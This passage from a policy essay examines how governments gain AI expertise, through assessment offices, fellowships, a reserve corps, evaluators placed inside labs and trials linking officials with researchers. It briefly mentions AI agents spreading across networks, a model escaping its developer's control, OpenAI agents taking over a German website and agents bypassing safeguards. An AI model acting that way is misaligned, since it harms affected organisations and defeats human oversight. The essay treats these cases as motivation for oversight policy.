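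The office closed in the 1990s as part of Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government, saving only about $45 million a year in today's money. Kosar, of the American Enterprise Institute, told Transformer that spending on Congress is a tiny share of the federal budget, but voters often assume that Congress already has too many staff. Few politicians want to argue otherwise, so an office that mainly serves legislators is easy to cut. If Ban and colleagues are right, the committees that had relied on the office most struggled to find research witnesses after it closed.

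The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has taken over part of the OTA's work. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that a new OTA would cost nearly $100 million a year, and thinks it would have to suit a Congress in which committees matter less than they did.

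Germany kept its equivalent office, and its parliament was one of the first to publish a study of generative AI, six months after ChatGPT's release. A country that had to create an office first could hardly have published one so soon. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology works on a smaller scale and is best known for briefings of a few pages, which suit members who won't read a long assessment.

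Kosar doubts that such offices can attract people at the cutting edge of AI. The offices may not need them, because staff who know much more than the average legislator can spot a bad argument and find a better expert. Such staff may also be more persuasive than lobbyists with the same expertise, as the legislative staffer was in *Limits of Lobbying*.

### Fellowships and secondments

Outside organisations help governments build expertise by training their staff or lending them specialists. The Foundation for American Innovation trains mid-career staff from Congress and the administration, and takes more senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. The Horizon Fellowship places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places technologists in members' offices. In Britain, the science department itself runs fellowships that bring people from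 industry into the public sector for a year.

Critics object that the American fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. A foundation that wants AI slowed down could gain influence in the same way. Under Hall and Deardorff's theory, a free staff member is an unusually generous legislative subsidy. If an office that spends eight hours a week on AI takes on a fellow who spends 40, the fellow does five-sixths of the office's AI work. Even a scrupulously fair fellow may spend that time on the problems that their training and the funder's interests have made familiar.

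Kosar considers both industry-funded and privately funded fellowships broadly good, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress should depend on others for staff it could hire itself. Until Congress hires them, turning fellows away would leave many offices relying on company briefings, which are more one-sided. An office could reduce the risk of funder influence by publishing who pays its fellow and keeping the fellow off bills in which the funder has a direct stake. If Congress paid into a common fund that chose and paid the fellows, no fellow would depend on a single donor.

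### Reserves for an emergency

Fellows join the government on a yearly schedule, which may be too slow in an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI describes scenarios in which AI agents spread across networks, or an attacker exploits a hidden flaw in an AI system that runs critical infrastructure. The US government would need specialists within days or weeks, and most of them work outside government.

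None of the main ways of hiring outside experts is suitable. One scheme lets the government share a visiting expert's salary with their employer, but it excludes for-profit companies, including the frontier developers. Another lets agencies appoint private-sector consultants but bars them from doing work that regular employees do. A third allows more freedom over the work but doesn't let the government share the cost with the expert's employer. Even these faster routes usually take three to six months.

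Security clearance can take longer. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest clearances can take from six months to more than a year. Many AI specialists in America are not citizens, so they can't get a clearance at all. If METR's trend holds, models' time horizons would grow about tenfold during a one-year wait.

The Institute for Law & AI proposes a national AI reserve corps. Specialists would be hired and cleared in advance, train together, and keep their ordinary jobs until the government called them up, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The corps would help the government get experts quickly, but it would do less to address conflicts of interest. Many candidates hold shares in AI companies, and few will sell them for a few weeks of public service. Their employers may also refuse to release them, because a company whose model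 has escaped its control will want to keep its best engineers.

A government could let a developer's engineers explain their own system while reservists who work elsewhere decide what to do about it. That would use the engineers' knowledge without asking them to judge their employer, but it only works if the reserve includes enough people from universities, nonprofits and other companies.

### Pay, hiring speed and turnover

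Low pay makes specialists harder to keep as well as to attract. The British institute still pays less than the private sector despite its exemption, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing excellent people into government. Interesting work and early access to models probably help, so the institute could also lose staff if it lost that access.

Slow hiring leaves more posts empty when people leave often. In a team of 50 where people stay two years on average and each replacement takes six months, about ten posts will be empty at any time. If people stayed four years, that would fall to between five and six. Filling posts in one month would cut it to two, even if people still left after two years. Faster hiring may also be cheaper than matching company salaries, though it can't replace the experience people gain by staying.

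Government loses expertise when an official leaves for industry, but the official may help the new employer understand what regulators need. The danger is that a tester who hopes to work for a developer will describe its model too gently. Requiring testers to wait before joining a company they have tested would reduce this risk, but it would also make the job less attractive to people who already accept lower pay.

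### Government evaluators inside AI companies

Some proposals from late 2026 would place government evaluators inside AI companies. One is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) also calls for evaluators inside labs, along with mandatory risk assessments and government power to block risky training.

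US officials test car safety by crashing cars into walls, measuring the damage and publishing the data, according to ABC News. Officials can buy a car to test, but they cannot buy an AI model that its developer has not released. An evaluator based at the developer's offices could watch a model during training and learn of accidents as they happen. Such an evaluator might have reported within days that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website.

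The evaluator could also read evidence that a company withholds from the public, such as the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Government staff could then use it to advise a minister in confidence.

Government inspectors who work beside a company's engineers for years may come to see problems as the engineers do. US nuclear regulators deal with this by moving the inspectors they station at power plants to other sites after some years. Rotation is harder with AI, because an evaluator who moves from one developer to its rival carries valuable secrets. Pairing a resident evaluator with a reviewer who works only from a government office would provide a second opinion and let the government rotate evaluators less often.

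The proposals also need money and time. Placing five evaluators in each of six companies, at $300,000 a person, would cost $9 million a year, almost the US centre's entire budget. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's current trend continues, time horizons would double five times over those 18 months, becoming 32 times as long.

Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". A large developer can afford to host evaluators more easily than a small one. Limiting the duty to companies that train the most capable models would answer much of that objection. The plan would still not help foreign governments, since placing American evaluators in American companies would leave the British institute as dependent on goodwill as before.

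Placing evaluators inside an AI company is of little use unless they have the right to see test logs and incident records that the company hasn't selected for them, and to speak privately with staff. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, some employees may be reluctant to talk unless the law protects them. If the evaluators reported only to a White House office, an administration could ignore a finding that embarrassed it, so the law should also require them to send serious findings to a bipartisan congressional committee, in secret if necessary.

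## What trials show about connecting officials with researchers

Few legislators' offices will ever employ an AI specialist, so most need a way to find outside researchers when a question comes up. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the help, have tested several ways to connect officials with researchers. None of these trials concerned AI except Schiff and Schiff's, in which they emailed state legislators.

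### The Research-to-Policy Collaboration

A team at Penn State University developed the Research-to-Policy Collaboration to help Congress use research on children and families. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

1. A trained "policy associate" meets an office's staff and asks what they are working on and what evidence would help.
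2. The team recruits researchers into a "rapid response network" and records what each of them knows about.
3. It trains them to explain research to policymakers without lobbying for or against particular bills.
4. The associates send an office's question to between 10 and 50 researchers in the right field, and match the office with those who share its interests.
5. They arrange a meeting. The office may then ask for a fact sheet, a briefing, a witness or comments on a draft bill.
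6. They ask the office what it needs next, and the cycle starts again.

This service starts from what the office wants to know, unlike an unsolicited report, which reflects what its author wants to say. The service is still a legislative subsidy in Hall and Deardorff's sense, because it helps legislators pursue aims they already have.

In a pilot, ten congressional offices made 79 requests for evidence, and about 30 researchers volunteered roughly 288 hours to answer them. The service cost about $1,600 per office. At that price, serving all 535 members of Congress would cost about $860,000, compared with the $22 million a year that the Office of Technology Assessment cost when it closed.

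Getting researchers to answer promptly was one of the harder parts. Scott and colleagues ran 23 quick experiments on ways to involve them, and several of the methods had no effect. Researchers responded about as often through a purpose-built online platform as by email. Neither digital badges nor reminders of how they would benefit from taking part increased their contributions.

### The trial in Congress

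In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues report a trial of the service that began in 2019 with 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers. They randomly assigned each office to the full service or to a control group that received publicly available research material. They also randomly assigned each researcher to the programme or to a standard course on working with policymakers.

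About six months later, staff in the programme offices valued research for understanding issues 7% more than staff in the control offices did (p = 0.04). Staff answered on a five-point scale, so if the control group averaged 4, the programme group would have averaged about 4.3. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they valued research for directly shaping a policy or for tactical use (defending or attacking a position someone already holds).

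This is weak evidence of a change in attitude. With three independent outcomes, a programme with no effect would have about a one-in-nine chance of producing at least one result this strong. Staff also knew what help they had received and may have wanted to be polite.

Bills provide evidence that does not depend on what staff said. Offices in the trial introduced 405 bills on children and families in six months, and 108 of those bills contained language about research. Crowley and colleagues report that 23.3% more programme offices than control offices introduced at least one bill with such language. Programme offices were no more likely than control offices to introduce bills on children and families in general.

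The 23.3% difference could be in percentage points or a relative increase. The paper's percentages imply that 60 of 92 offices introduced a bill with research language. Assuming two equal groups of 46, a difference in percentage points would mean that about 35 programme offices and 25 control offices did so. A relative increase would mean about 33 and 27, a gap that chance could easily explain. The team describes the difference as statistically significant, which fits the percentage-point reading better.

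Part of the programme's effect on researchers was to prevent a decline in their contact with policymakers. Contact fell in the control group as the trial went on but stayed roughly the same among participants, who also learned more about the lobbying rules.

### Research language and better policy

Coders looked for bills that referred to studies, statistics or scientific evidence, or that called for new research. A bill could therefore qualify by citing a weak study, or by ordering a new one to let Congress put off a decision. The trial also counted bills that offices introduced, few of which normally become law.

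*To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, an article by the service's developers in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a review of 30 years of federal bills on behavioural health, which found that bills mentioning scientific evidence were over three times more likely to become law. But this may be because offices that prepare bills thoroughly are better at both citing research and winning votes. Passing also doesn't show that a bill is good policy.

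Politicians can cite plenty of research and still ignore most of the evidence. The Journalist's Resource describes an analysis of 25 years of US policy documents that found very little overlap between the studies Democrats and Republicans cite. Two committees could each cite many studies in their bills and propose opposite policies. To find out whether the service improves policy, someone would have to judge whether the bills represented the evidence fairly and, later, whether the laws worked.

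### Why the result may not carry over to AI

The service suited child and family policy because universities hold much of the relevant research, and a finding about how to prevent child abuse may stay useful for years. With frontier AI, companies hold much of the best evidence and employ many of the specialists. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would more than triple in the six months between the trial's two surveys.

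Relying on volunteers is also riskier with AI. The specialists with the most time to help Congress may be those whose employers or funders want them to do it. Training them not to lobby does little to reduce the conflicts of interest created by shares they own or grants they hope to win. The service's developers acknowledge that researchers and policymakers need to prepare for disagreement and controversy. An office could ask a routine question about AI and get opposite answers from two well-qualified people.

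The staff in the trial already worked on issues affecting children and families, and could say what they needed. An aide who is new to AI may not know what to ask for, so the first meeting would have to help the aide work that out.

### Emailed summaries

Because meetings take a lot of staff time, the Penn State team also tested SCOPE, a service that sends research by email. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023), they randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees to receive up to 75 emails between March 2020 and March 2021, and 1,016 to receive none. In each email, a named researcher linked to a short summary of research relevant to the pandemic and offered to answer questions.

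Legislators who received the emails wrote 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that contained research language (95% confidence interval from 4% to 48%). The absolute difference was small. Over 16 months, legislators in the email group averaged 1.59 such posts, compared with 1.36 in the control group, and about 70% of legislators wrote none. Scott and colleagues estimate that the emails produced 789 extra posts, or one for about every 290 emails if every legislator received all 75.

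The trial did not measure whether the posts were accurate, so a legislator who misread a study counted as much as one who explained it well. Since the control group received no emails, it also cannot show whether SCOPE works better than an ordinary mailing list.

Summaries of these trials contain errors that an aide who read nothing else would repeat. The SCOPE paper's abstract says that recipients wrote 31% fewer posts about creating or sharing new knowledge, but the ratio in its results is 0.31, which means 69% fewer. Penn State's *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence* says that legislators in the congressional trial introduced 23% more bills that cited research, but the trial's figure compared numbers of offices, not bills.

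Evidence-to-Impact Collaborative's *Advancing relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* (2022) describes four further trials of ways to get legislators to notice an email. The most reliable were putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and choosing recipients by committee. How common a problem was in the recipient's state made little difference.

### Briefings in a state legislature

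Zelizer measured whether legislators supported a bill, which is closer to a policy decision than a social media post is. While interning for a state legislature's veterans caucus, he offered one-to-one briefings to 76 legislators. The study covered 16 bills, and each legislator received briefings on four of them, chosen at random. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had been briefed on and 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6).

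One case suggests that the briefings did more than make legislators friendlier to a bill by drawing attention to it. One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which the briefings pointed out. Legislators who heard about the error were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor that bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it, even though its sponsor had corrected the error by then. This is encouraging, but only about 19 legislators received a briefing on each bill, so 17 points amounts to about three votes.

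The effect of briefings also spread within offices. Legislators who shared an office with someone who had been briefed became more likely to support the bill, and this effect was nearly 80% as large as that of being briefed directly. It appeared only with bills that reached a vote. Briefing one member of a shared office may therefore be enough, as long as that member understands the briefing.

Briefings had the most effect on legislators who were already inclined to agree, so they widened the gap between supporters and opponents. Group discussion narrowed the gap. When a bipartisan caucus of new members discussed randomly chosen bills, support for those bills rose most among members of the party that had not sponsored them.

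Every legislator Zelizer approached accepted a briefing, but he worked inside the legislature's building, party leaders had approved the project, and no registered lobbyist in the state represented veterans. An outsider would be unlikely to get the same response, and a legislator briefed on an AI bill might hear a different account from a developer's lobbyist the same afternoon.

### How officials revise their beliefs

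An official can welcome a study and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In the standard model of learning from evidence,

new belief = old belief + k × (finding − old belief)

where k is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the study's estimate. Suppose an official expects 20 serious AI incidents a year, and a study estimates 40. If the belief and the study are equally uncertain, k is 1/2 and the official should now expect 30. If the study's variance is three times as large as the belief's, k is 1/4 and the official should expect 25.

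Vivalt and Coville tested how closely people follow this model in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023). They surveyed 400 officials, aid workers and researchers, mostly at development banks and their workshops. Participants estimated the effects of programmes such as school meals. They then saw new results, which the experimenters had varied at random, and estimated again. They responded more to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to how precise the results were. The ranges they finally gave for the effects were 31% narrower than the model would justify.

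Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in these biases between officials and researchers. Only about 84 of the participants were officials, so the study could have missed a modest difference, but an office should not assume that researchers are immune. Participants came closer to the model when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals. An adviser could therefore say "this estimate is based on 12 incidents" rather than rely on a margin of error.

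Officials also care about who gives the advice and where the evidence comes from. In an experiment reported in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024), officials would accept a programme with a 5.4 percentage point smaller gain in school enrolment if a local expert recommended it, and a 6.4 point smaller gain if the evidence came from their own country. Nakajima (2021) found that US education officials preferred large studies from places like their own, but did not prefer experiments to weaker observational studies.

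Officials have good reason to prefer local evidence on some AI questions, such as whether their country's regulator can handle 500 reports a year. But a test of whether a model can break into computers applies equally wherever people use the same model, so officials who discount it because it was done abroad lose useful evidence.

### From a finding to a policy

The strongest evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) includes an experiment with 764 municipal officials, in which chance helped decide who saw the result of a study on early childhood programmes. On average, officials who saw a result moved their beliefs towards it, and moved them further when the study was larger, but about a quarter did not change their beliefs at all.

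They then ran a trial with 1,818 mayors at a convention. They invited about half of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9% attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the chance of sending them by 10 percentage points. Averaged over all the invited mayors, including those who did not attend, the increase was about four points.

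Reminder letters are cheap, and few people object to them. A rule that AI developers opposed would face more resistance. Hjort and colleagues also note that the mayors might have responded as strongly to a recommendation with no research behind it.

Governments often ignore evidence even when they helped to produce it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials in which 30 US cities had tested changes to their letters and emails, such as a simpler notice about unpaid traffic fines. The cities adopted only 27% of the changes, and the trial results made little difference to which ones they adopted.

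| Trials | Share of changes adopted |
|---|---|
| Negative result | 25% |
| Positive result that could be due to chance | 25% |
| Statistically significant positive result | 30% |
| The city already sent a similar message | 67% |
| The city created a new message for the trial | 12% |

DellaVigna and colleagues blame inertia. If a city already sends a letter, somebody only has to change the wording, but a new letter needs someone to take responsibility for sending it. Forgetfulness does not seem to be the reason, since 14 of 15 city staff who remembered the results recalled them correctly. City employees said it would help most if their leaders made the change a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful options.

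Officials may also have aims that a trial does not measure. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa, 2025) found that paying people in Japan to exercise added about 1,000 steps a day, while donating to charity on their behalf added none. But policymakers choosing between programmes also cared about outcomes other than steps, so an official who prefers a programme with weak results may understand the evidence and want the programme for another reason.

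### A worked example: which AI incidents to report

Suppose a state legislator's aide has three weeks to draft the part of a bill that says which incidents AI developers must report. The aide could combine methods from these trials with ordinary good practice.

| Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Establish what the office needs, find and train researchers, arrange meetings and follow up | One trial in Congress, which tested the whole package and not each step |
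| Split the question into technical, legal and operational parts | Reasonable practice, untested in these trials |
| Record each adviser's interests | Reasonable practice, untested in these trials |
| Put the same questions to opposing experts | Reasonable practice, untested in these trials |
| Brief the legislator in person | A randomised experiment in one state legislature |
| Say how many cases an estimate rests on | A survey experiment with officials, aid workers and researchers |
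| Build the answer into an existing routine | A comparison of city trials, in which chance did not decide who had a routine |
| Set a date to revisit the answer | Reasonable practice, untested in these trials |

The aide first asks why the legislator wants the reports. A rule about injuries may be enough if the aim is to compensate victims, but to catch dangerous behaviour early, the rule has to cover incidents in which nobody was hurt. In this example, the legislator wants early notice.

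The technical question is which events reveal a danger before it causes harm, and whether a developer's records would show them. Engineers who investigate incidents at AI companies should know, as should outside evaluators and security staff at an organisation that AI agents have attacked, such as Hugging Face. The legal question is which companies must report, what stays confidential and whether the rule conflicts with federal law. The legislature's own lawyers can start on this, then hear from one lawyer who represents developers and one who represents people harmed by products. The operational question is how many reports will arrive, who will read them and what happens next. The best people to ask are officials who already handle such reports, in California or at the EU's AI Office.

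The aide can find more names by asking each adviser which knowledgeable person disagrees with them most. This helps keep the list from filling up with one person's friends. The aide also records each person's employer, funders, shareholdings, recent clients and public positions on the bill. An engineer who owns shares in a developer can still explain what its logs record, but the aide should get a second opinion on what the rule would cost.

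The experts then answer the same questions in writing, before seeing each other's answers. Suppose the draft requires a report whenever an AI agent "bypasses a safeguard". An engineer at a developer predicts 2,000 reports a year, and an evaluator whose funders want stricter rules predicts 200. At fifteen minutes a report, reading them would take 500 hours by the first estimate and 50 by the second. The aide asks how they got their figures and learns that the engineer counted every attempt, while the evaluator counted only successful ones. Much of their disagreement was about the meaning of "bypasses", which the legislator can settle by deciding whether failed attempts matter.

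If the experts still disagree, the aide can ask what evidence would change their minds and whether a developer could supply it. The aide can also use real cases, such as asking each expert whether the draft would cover the OpenAI agents that took over a German website, and whether it should. A definition that sounds sensible but misses that case would not give this legislator the early notice they want.

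The aide then briefs the legislator in person, giving both sides' best answers, their interests and the number of cases behind each estimate. A colleague from the other party could join, since discussing bills in a bipartisan group won support across party lines in Zelizer's experiment.

Finally, the aide sets a date to review the answer, perhaps six months after the first reports arrive. A legislature may not be able to amend the law that quickly, so the bill could let the agency adjust the definition within limits. The review is more likely to happen if it is part of a hearing the committee already holds every year, such as the one on the agency's budget. It should happen sooner if the agency receives more reports than its staff can read, or if a serious incident comes to light that no developer had to report.
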